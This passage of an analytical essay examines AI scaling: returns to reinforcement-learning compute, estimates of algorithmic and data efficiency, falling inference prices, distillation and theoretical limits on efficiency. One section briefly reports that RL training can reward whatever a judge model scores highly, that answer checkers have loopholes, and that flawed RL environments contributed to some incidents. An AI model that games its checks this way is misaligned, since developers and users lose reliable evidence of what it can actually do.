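These gains took little extra compute only because the amount used for RL started at almost nothing. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used 3.75% as much compute on RL as on pretraining for its reasoning model R1-Zero, according to Khatri and colleagues. In the next table, pretraining uses 1 unit of compute, and each row has ten times as much RL compute as the row before.

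| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each step down the table is worth the same threefold increase in thinking. The step from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 0.09 units of compute and cuts the compute needed to run the model at a given level of performance by two thirds. It therefore saves compute overall if running the model would otherwise have taken more than 0.135 units. The step from 1 to 10 takes 9 units, so it saves compute only if running the model would otherwise have taken more than 13.5 units. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much RL as pretraining by July 2025, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

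Ord also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match the gain from a new generation of GPT. Each generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Two earlier studies had found that using about 1,000 times the inference compute gives the same gain as that increase. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so matching a generation would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

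The estimate of a million is much less certain than the slope. One of the two studies was about board-game programs, and both predate reasoning models. Doubling the number of factors of ten also doubles any error in that number. If 100 times the pretraining were worth only 100 times the inference, the estimate would be 10,000 instead of a million, which would still be expensive but not absurd.

The slope comes from one company's charts of one kind of test, and it is far gentler than the one Khatri and colleagues found. Assuming a ceiling of 100% and a starting point near zero, Ord's figures correspond to a B of about 0.3, compared with their 2. This is probably because they kept the model and the problems fixed, so their run used up what the model could learn from those problems. OpenAI has not described its training problems, but a larger and more varied supply would let a model keep improving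 for longer. The gentler slope may therefore be closer to what a developer gets by continually adding new problems.

### What later models imply for the argument

Ord predicted that 10 times as much RL might produce one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a revised version from November 2025, allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much. After that, RL could no longer be scaled cheaply.

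*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR investigated Anthropic's models and found that ability has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This does not refute Ord's claim about RL, because pretraining also improved quickly in 2026 and accounts for part of the gain.

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that simply adding RL compute played a limited role in recent progress. In Ord's illustration, o3's pretraining took about 10^25 operations and its RL a tenth of that. Even a model that spent almost all of its 10^26 operations on RL would therefore have had only about 100 times as much RL as o3. By Ord's rule, that would raise the score on a test like AIME from about a third to two thirds, the same gain as from ten times as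 much thinking. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Ord's rule may well be right for a developer who adds compute and changes nothing else. It was less useful as a forecast because developers also changed the method and the base model, and Khatri and colleagues had shown that both can raise the ceiling. Ord's broader worry, that companies were losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, rested partly on the belief that pretraining had stalled, which the loss curves published a year later contradict. Nobody outside the companies can test his rule properly, since the companies do not publish how much compute they used for RL on their 2026 models.

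### Tasks that nobody can check or repeat in bulk

RL needs a reliable way to judge success. For an essay or a strategy, a developer can use another model as the judge, but the training then favours whatever the judge scores highly, which may not be good work. Even programs that check answers can have loopholes. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Adding environments is therefore worthwhile only if the developer can keep their quality high.

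The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task suited to reinforcement learning must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. Coding is ideal because developers can copy a software project as often as they like. Ordering something from a website is just as easy to check, but progress there was slower, partly because a shop will block a thousand bots that try the same purchase. Developers can build replicas of websites instead. This takes a lot of work, but Patel expects models to do it themselves as they get better at coding.

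Replicas will not solve the problem for tasks such as founding a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and nobody can replay the same election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered. Current training needs enormous numbers of attempts, far more than the few from which people learn.

Developers hope that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be checked. If a model learns to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them in thousands of different environments, it may be able to do the same in a real business. Khatri and colleagues found that training on one set of mathematics problems also improved results on AIME, but AIME is much closer to those problems than politics is. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which builds environments for AI developers, says there is proof of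 some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Scale AI has an interest in this view, since weak generalisation means that developers must buy more environments, but METR's November results on tasks that require judgement also suggest that generalisation is limited.

If skills carry over poorly between fields, returns to RL will differ by field. They could stay high in mathematics and programming and run out early in management or law. Dwarkesh thinks the solution is for models to learn from their daily work. He estimates that running models for customers takes 30% to 50% of a developer's compute, and almost none of the experience from that use currently improves the models.

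A task can also be out of reach because the base model never succeeds at it. But a model that practises on easier problems may occasionally solve harder ones, and can then learn from those successes. Khatri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment called ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of RL led a model with 1.5 billion parameters to strategies its base model had not shown. Better pretraining has a similar effect. If it raises the success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a group of 16 attempts is about nine times as likely to contain a success, so the model learns far more from the same RL budget.

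## How fast algorithms and data are making training cheaper

A developer who relies on compute alone has to keep multiplying it to make steady progress. Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, or a higher ability with the same compute. Published estimates of the saving range from about twofold to about sixtyfold a year. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

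### What effective compute measures

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and it scores 60% on a test. A year later, a rival's model gets the same score with 3 × 10^24 operations. The newer methods need a third of the compute, so efficiency has tripled.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If new methods are three times as efficient as the reference year's, a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations has an effective compute of 27 × 10^24, because the old methods would have needed that many operations to match the result. If a developer using the new methods also has four times as much compute as one using the old methods, its effective compute is 12 times as large.

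Such gains can offset steep diminishing returns. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, that would take about 2.8 years without better methods, but only about 1.6 years if efficiency also tripled every year.

The definition assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. It also doesn't specify whether better training data counts as an algorithm. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" to cover both algorithms and data.

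### A halving every eight months

The best-known estimate covers the years from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected the results of more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text. About 231 of the models came with enough information to use. The researchers started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective values that grow over time:

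L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's date and Y₀ is the reference year. The rates a and b measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more useful. A fitting program finds the rates that best account for the lower loss of later models compared with earlier ones of the same size, trained on the same amount of text.

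Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of data (D), so gains in effective parameters and effective data multiply. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would grow by a factor of 2 × 4 = 8 in 24 months, or one doubling every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means it fell 2.8-fold each year (range 1.8 to 5.3), which later writers often round to threefold. Over the whole period, the reduction compounds to a factor of about 22,000, or a little over four factors of ten. Training compute itself grew by about seven factors of ten, so it supplied roughly 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

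The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. The researchers compared about 90 versions of their formula, and some in which the exponents α and β differed or changed over time predicted new data almost as well as the one they chose. So they could not tell from their data whether better methods saved the same proportion of compute at every scale. They also treated all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of one for the effect of the other. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the essay for Epoch AI, calls this objection potentially devastating.

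### Improvements that pay only at large scale

If methods really improved 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to take a modern model, undo the improvements and see most of that factor reappear. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried this with small models. They reversed one design choice at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested five kinds of choice:

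- the activation function, which sets how each artificial neuron responds to its input
- the way the model keeps track of word order
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range
- the learning-rate schedule
- the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters

Most of these changes less than doubled efficiency. The researchers also compared a modern Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an LSTM, the standard type of network before the Transformer appeared in 2017. At small scale, the Transformer with all its later refinements was 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

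Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for innovations they had not tested: a factor of 3 for better data, about 1.6 for better tokenizers and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The total came to about 76, which is 290 times too small.

Training models of different sizes revealed most of the missing factor. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The extrapolated gap at 2017 compute budgets was 77 times. The Transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

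If reducible loss falls as C^−p with the old method and C^−q with the new one, where q is larger than p, the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed for a given loss grows as C^(1 − p/q). The team's figures imply that this saving roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, undoing the refinements made to the Transformer since 2017 shifted the curve but hardly changed its slope.

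Switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's also matters more in larger runs. The two lead to similar models at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but Kaplan's advice leaves larger models increasingly short of training data. The table shows the estimated gains since 2012 for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
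|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's advice | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could make up the difference.

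Developers with small compute budgets gained far less. For a run of 10^16 operations, efficiency rose only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 30% a year. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would have produced in ten years. For developers whose runs grew to the typical 2023 budget in the table, efficiency rose an average of 2.1-fold a year.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose developers had adopted a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then changed only the size of their training runs. Their efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady series of inventions may therefore come from two old ones becoming more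 valuable as training runs grow, and that part would stop if the runs stopped growing.

The case rests on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformers had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, about 100,000 times less than the budgets in the table. A small error in either slope becomes a large error when extrapolated that far. Epoch AI extrapolated from an earlier version of the results to a gain of more than 20,000 times at 10^23 operations, but the revised figures imply about 7,000. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

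These two inventions also cannot explain the most recent progress. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Old inventions cannot become much more valuable through scale if training compute barely grows. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used modest training compute, which also suggests that the recent gains came from elsewhere. Newer methods, better data and reinforcement learning are more likely causes.

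### Better models or better text

Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested models and data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations, so that a 2019 model could learn from 2025 data and vice versa.

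The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the latest was that of OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, came from much wider scrapes of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise the text that improves a model most. Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because comparing loss would have been unfair to models that had learned from different kinds of text.

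At the largest budget, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so developers could benefit from new data without a new model. If the gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times per year. That is below the usual figure of three times per year, which fits the finding that progress has been slower for small models.

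The 12-fold gain from data is much larger than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for. Their figure describes the spread among most of the older web datasets, while UltraFineWeb is newer and more heavily filtered. The choice of test probably also contributes to the gap, because a filter that favours educational text should help a model answer exam questions more than it helps the model predict an arbitrary web page.

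It is less clear whether data matters as much in large runs. With 10^19 operations and 20 tokens per parameter, a developer can train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 dataset was large enough for that, so most of the measured gain must come from better text rather than more of it. By the same rule, a run of 10^26 operations, ten million times larger, would need about 18 trillion tokens, and the developer would have to repeat the 2019 dataset 2,000 times. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the benefit of a larger dataset, which is essential to a large run.

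Data quality may matter less in a large run. A small model has little capacity, so every useless page it learns from leaves less room for better material. Patel and Han suggest that a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn what is valuable. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer who then repeats it dozens of times gets worse results than one who uses a larger, less selective dataset. Leading developers need especially large datasets because they train some models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for their size. They do this because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

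The 3.7-fold gain from models probably understates their importance too. Much research on model design aims to keep large runs from failing. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can slow the run. None of this is a serious problem at 10^19 operations. An invention that makes a run of 10^26 operations possible might therefore bring no measurable gain in these experiments.

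The only evidence here from larger runs is mixed. In a 2024 comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for one carefully filtered dataset, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another at budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 operations. Data quality still mattered at those sizes. Nobody has published a similar comparison near 10^26 operations, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is good evidence about small models but only suggestive about the largest ones.

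### Catching up with an existing model

Other estimates measure how quickly developers can match an ability that someone has already reached. Researchers choose a score, find the first model that reached it, and then look for later models that reached it with less training compute. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate of catch-up. Unlike the 2024 study, this method also counts improvements in reinforcement learning and other later stages of training.

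For models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI lists a median estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given score fell 16-fold a year. The estimate rises to nearly 60-fold if the score levels are averaged with different weights. At 16-fold a year, if a model took 10^25 operations to train, an equally capable model a year later would take about 6 × 10^23.

The main objection is that these results are unstable. Each line passes through only a few models, and the slopes at different scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. If the first model on a line used more compute than necessary, later progress can look much faster than it was. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 244 million over a year, which is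 implausibly fast for improvements in methods. The gap was so large because xAI had used more compute than the best methods required.

Critics suspected that two such models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were responsible for the whole result. A new calculation without them still gave a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold, so this objection mostly failed. Two other objections remain, and both imply that the measured saving is too large. Newer models often think for longer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Developers may also tune newer models to well-known tests, so a newer model can match an older one's score without matching its ability.

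Comparing two models gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute in other GPT models. Ho guesses that the overall gain, including the later stages of training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

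Ho finds even the middle of that range hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a 10-fold gain each year would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency. Yet both models are Transformers, though they differ in many details. Their similarity is one reason to think that data, larger scale and help from other models account for much of the gain.

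### What distillation adds

When developers use one model to help train another, they often use distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The student learns from the teacher's answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. The probabilities are more informative than ordinary text because they also cover plausible alternatives to each token. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

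By the usual accounting, this is a gain of more than 30-fold, but that figure omits the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations to train a teacher and 10^24 to train a student that matches last year's best model, which took 10^25. A chart of training compute would show a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though the developer could not have made the student without first training a teacher on ten times as much compute as last year's best model.

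Distillation saves money for anyone who wants an existing level of ability, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to surpass the best model, because no better teacher exists. Epoch AI points out that the idea of effective compute doesn't hold for distillation. A threefold gain in efficiency should let a developer reach a higher ability with the same compute, but distillation only makes an existing ability cheaper to reproduce.

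Distillation can keep raising efficiency long after developers first adopt it, because teachers keep improving. If a developer distils a better teacher into a student of the same size every year, the student will probably improve every year too, even if the method of distillation never changes. Progress at the frontier, including progress that came from using more compute, then shows up as efficiency gains among smaller models.

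Distillation helps explain how quickly cheap models follow expensive ones. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Distillation is probably only part of the explanation, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find rapid progress. These studies may miss some distilled models, however, since developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation.

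The most important rate for judging diminishing returns is how quickly better methods improve the best models at a given budget. It is also the hardest to measure. A direct test would be to train a model with 2023 methods and 2026 compute, then compare it with a current model, but no developer has a commercial reason to pay for that. Catch-up rates are a poor substitute because distillation makes them overstate progress at the frontier.

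### The price of a fixed score

Customers pay for answers rather than training runs, so several researchers have measured how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined test results with the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the price of running a whole test by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens the model used. Studies that look only at the price per token find larger falls, but newer models often use more tokens per question.

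For the models that offered the best value at each date, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The researchers separated the effects of competition, hardware and algorithms on this fall. To remove the effect of competition, which reduces companies' margins, they looked only at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can host the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They also divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation.

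The agreement with the threefold figure for training is largely a coincidence. The training figure measures the compute needed to reach a given loss between 2012 and 2023, while the other measures the cost of running a model that achieves a given test score in 2024 and 2025. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, but this raises the training cost.

A more recent estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

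That fall was faster than the average because prices drop most steeply at first. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. The easiest savings may also come first. In either case, the price of each level of performance falls more slowly over time, but the average rate of decline stays high because developers keep reaching new levels.

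The 13-fold figure includes cheaper hardware and thinner margins, so it does not contradict a threefold gain from algorithms. In the 2024 and 2025 data, those other causes contributed a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3. If they contributed as much to the newer figure, algorithms would account for about 4- to 8-fold a year. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different tests and periods. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* also notes that Epoch AI tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years.

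The next table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Estimate | Fall per year | What falls |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold | Pretraining compute for a given test score, in small runs |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | Pretraining compute for a given loss, in runs that grow each year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | Pretraining compute for a given loss |
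| Catch-up estimate, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Training compute of the most efficient model with a given score, not counting any teacher |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024 to 2025 | 5- to 10-fold, about 3-fold from algorithms | Price of running a model to get a given score |
| Roodman and Bye, since 2023 | 13-fold | Lowest cost of running a model to get a given score |

Frontier models, by contrast, became 3 to 18 times as expensive to run on a test each year, according to the price study by Gundlach and colleagues, because they were larger and used more reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. The gap was much smaller on competition mathematics and software engineering, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without adding to the cost of each answer.

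Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Developers have used their efficiency gains to build more capable models, and have also spent more. The price of last year's abilities can therefore fall rapidly even if returns at the frontier are diminishing.

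## How much efficiency could still be gained

Better methods cannot keep reducing the computation needed for training forever. A computer with finite memory can run only finitely many different programs, so for any task, one of them uses the least computation. Nobody can calculate where that limit lies for training a language model, so researchers have compared current methods with the human brain, the physics of computing and the history of other algorithms.

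### Learning from fewer words

People learn from far less text than language models do. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 15 waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 200 million words in 18 years. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had about 50,000 times as much text as an 18-year-old, and one trained on 200 trillion has had about a million times as much.

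One objection is that evolution trained the brain long before the child was born, while a model starts from nothing. Dwarkesh replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, though its 3 billion letters take up less than 1 gigabyte at two bits each, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution more probably supplied a good way of learning, which each child uses from the start. If so, evolution was the search that found the method, and researchers who found an equally good one would not have to repeat that search for every model.

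Children also see, hear and touch things. Dwarkesh estimates that counting all the senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He answers that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. But blind people still hear and deaf people still see, so this shows only that no single sense of these is essential, not that a mind could develop from 200 million words alone.

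A model also contains much more knowledge than any one person, spanning law, medicine and dozens of programming languages. A fairer comparison might therefore be with everything a thousand specialists have heard and read, although much of that would overlap. The table shows how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Human experience counted | Tokens | Model with 10 trillion tokens | Model with 200 trillion tokens |
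|---|---|---|---|
| One person's words | 200 million | 50,000 times as much | 1,000,000 times |
| One person's words and senses | about 100 billion | 100 times | 2,000 times |
| The words of 1,000 specialists | 200 billion | 50 times | 1,000 times |

But breadth cannot explain the gap in single skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Dwarkesh estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as preparation.

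Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain, with about 100 trillion synapses, may be some 20 times the size of a leading model. The Chinchilla law puts a limit on how much size alone could help. In a compute-optimal run, limited size and limited data add about equally to the loss. An infinitely large model would lose nothing to limited size, so it could reach the same loss with twice as much coming from limited data. Under the corrected constants, that would take about a seventh of the data. Dwarkesh puts the saving at about tenfold. If a model is kept small so that it is cheap to run, and is trained on 100 times the optimal amount of data for its size, the same formula gives a saving of about 180-fold. The commercial choice to train smaller models on more data therefore explains part of the 50,000-fold difference, but most of it would remain even at infinite size.

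Dwarkesh doubts that developers have made much progress on this kind of efficiency in recent years, and attributes most of the improvement in models to more and better data. Developers may have little reason to prioritize this efficiency. A company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of uses, so even very wasteful training can be profitable.

### The brain's computation

A learner that needs fewer examples doesn't necessarily need less computation, because it may do more work on each one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. Spread over 18 years, that is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, or 18 for each synapse.

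This figure is very uncertain because nobody knows how much arithmetic it would take to reproduce what a synapse does. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second for the whole brain. Over 18 years, that comes to between 6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^25 operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, uses 100 times as much computation as Forethought's figure for a person. Across Carlsmith's range, the ratio is anywhere from 2 to 18,000. The gap in computation is much smaller than the gap in data because the brain performs more operations per word. On Forethought's figure, it performs about 5 × 10^15 for every word a person hears or reads. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens with 10^26 operations takes 10^13 per token, 500 times fewer. The hundredfold gap in computation is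 more relevant to algorithmic progress than the gap in data, at least while developers have enough data.

Forethought arrived at a larger gap by starting from GPT-6, which did not yet exist. It assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, 100,000 times its figure for a person. Most of the models that Anthropic built to compete with the real GPT-6 took less than a thousandth of the assumed amount.

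Forethought then adds another 4 to 10 factors of ten, because the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their time on focused study, and their teaching material could be much better. Evolution produced the brain through blind search, within the limits of biology. The large differences between people also suggest room for improvement. Adding the first five factors of ten gives a total of 9 to 15. The midpoint, 12, is a trillionfold gain in efficiency.

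Starting from 10^26 operations instead lowers the range to between 6 and 12 orders of magnitude. Either starting point is valid only if the model can do roughly what an educated adult can. If it can't, matching the adult would take more compute, and the gap would be wider.

The 4 to 10 extra factors are also a judgement rather than a measurement. One reason given for them is that the brain is severely undertrained. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses should receive 2 × 10^15 tokens, ten million times the number of words it gets. But that rule describes today's language models, and the brain's ability to learn from so little is the best evidence that it doesn't follow it.

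### Limits set by physics

The limits on hardware are easier to calculate. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 per joule, so they could in principle become about three million times as efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond this limit.

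Forethought treats energy as the limit on the number of chips. AI chips consumed 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. Together, these increases could give AI about 300,000 times as much energy.

| Source of improvement | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 (range 10^9 to 10^15) |
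| More efficient chips of current types | about 200 times |
| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 10^6 |
| More chips, with energy available on Earth | about 10^5 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | about 10^14 |

Forethought estimates that the possible gains from software, chips at Landauer's limit and energy on Earth multiply to a factor of 10^23. It calls its essay a rough research note and says it has limited confidence in the methods. The estimate leaves out regulation and other human constraints, and Forethought accepts that progress could slow long before reaching any of these limits.

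If software efficiency kept tripling every year, the rate measured for 2012 to 2023, a further gain of 12 factors of ten would take about 25 years, and 6 factors of ten would take about 13. Even the lower figure would mean that today's methods are not close to their limit. But unlike the estimate for chips, these software estimates don't follow from any law of physics.

### How other algorithms have improved

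Older branches of computing show how improvement can end. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains the methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. The paper counted a new method as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier methods.

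About half the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a new method needed computation that grew much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem, as the old method's had. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. Only 18% of families improved faster than hardware at a thousand items, but 43% did at a billion. The gain from a better algorithm often grows with the size of the problem, much as the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run.

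Progress also slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms were already optimal, that the easy ideas had run out, or that researchers had moved on to approximate methods. They do not count how many families had reached a proven optimum.

The first method for finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum, from 1977, took about n^3 steps for n numbers. Researchers cut this to n^2, then to n log n, and in 1982 to n. For a million numbers, the 1982 method takes about a trillionth as many steps as the first. Nobody has reduced the growth further, because every method has to read all n numbers.

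Training a language model has no such simple floor. The study covers only problems with an exact answer that the algorithm is guaranteed to find, and learning from text is not one of them. Its results are a reason to expect uneven progress, but they don't show which kind of family AI training resembles.

### A ceiling that rested on an assumption

For many problems, computer scientists believed they knew why progress had stopped, and their explanation often relied on 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The best method in August 2026 took about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under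 which better methods could not bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. Under a stronger version, SETH, the lowest achievable base gets arbitrarily close to 2 as the conditions involve more variables.

Researchers used these hypotheses to argue that other algorithms were already optimal. For example, the textbook method for computing edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another, takes about n^2 steps. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that a method taking n^1.99 steps would refute SETH. The Boston Globe's headline was "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution that Doesn't Exist." Indyk objected in *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016) that the article mentioned only near the end that the result depended on SETH, although the paper's title included this condition. But his best guess, like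 that of most people he had asked, was that SETH was true.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute both hypotheses. The algorithms' running time is 2 to a power of about n log log n / √(log n). This power grows slightly more slowly than n, so if the running time is written as cⁿ, c approaches 1 as n increases.

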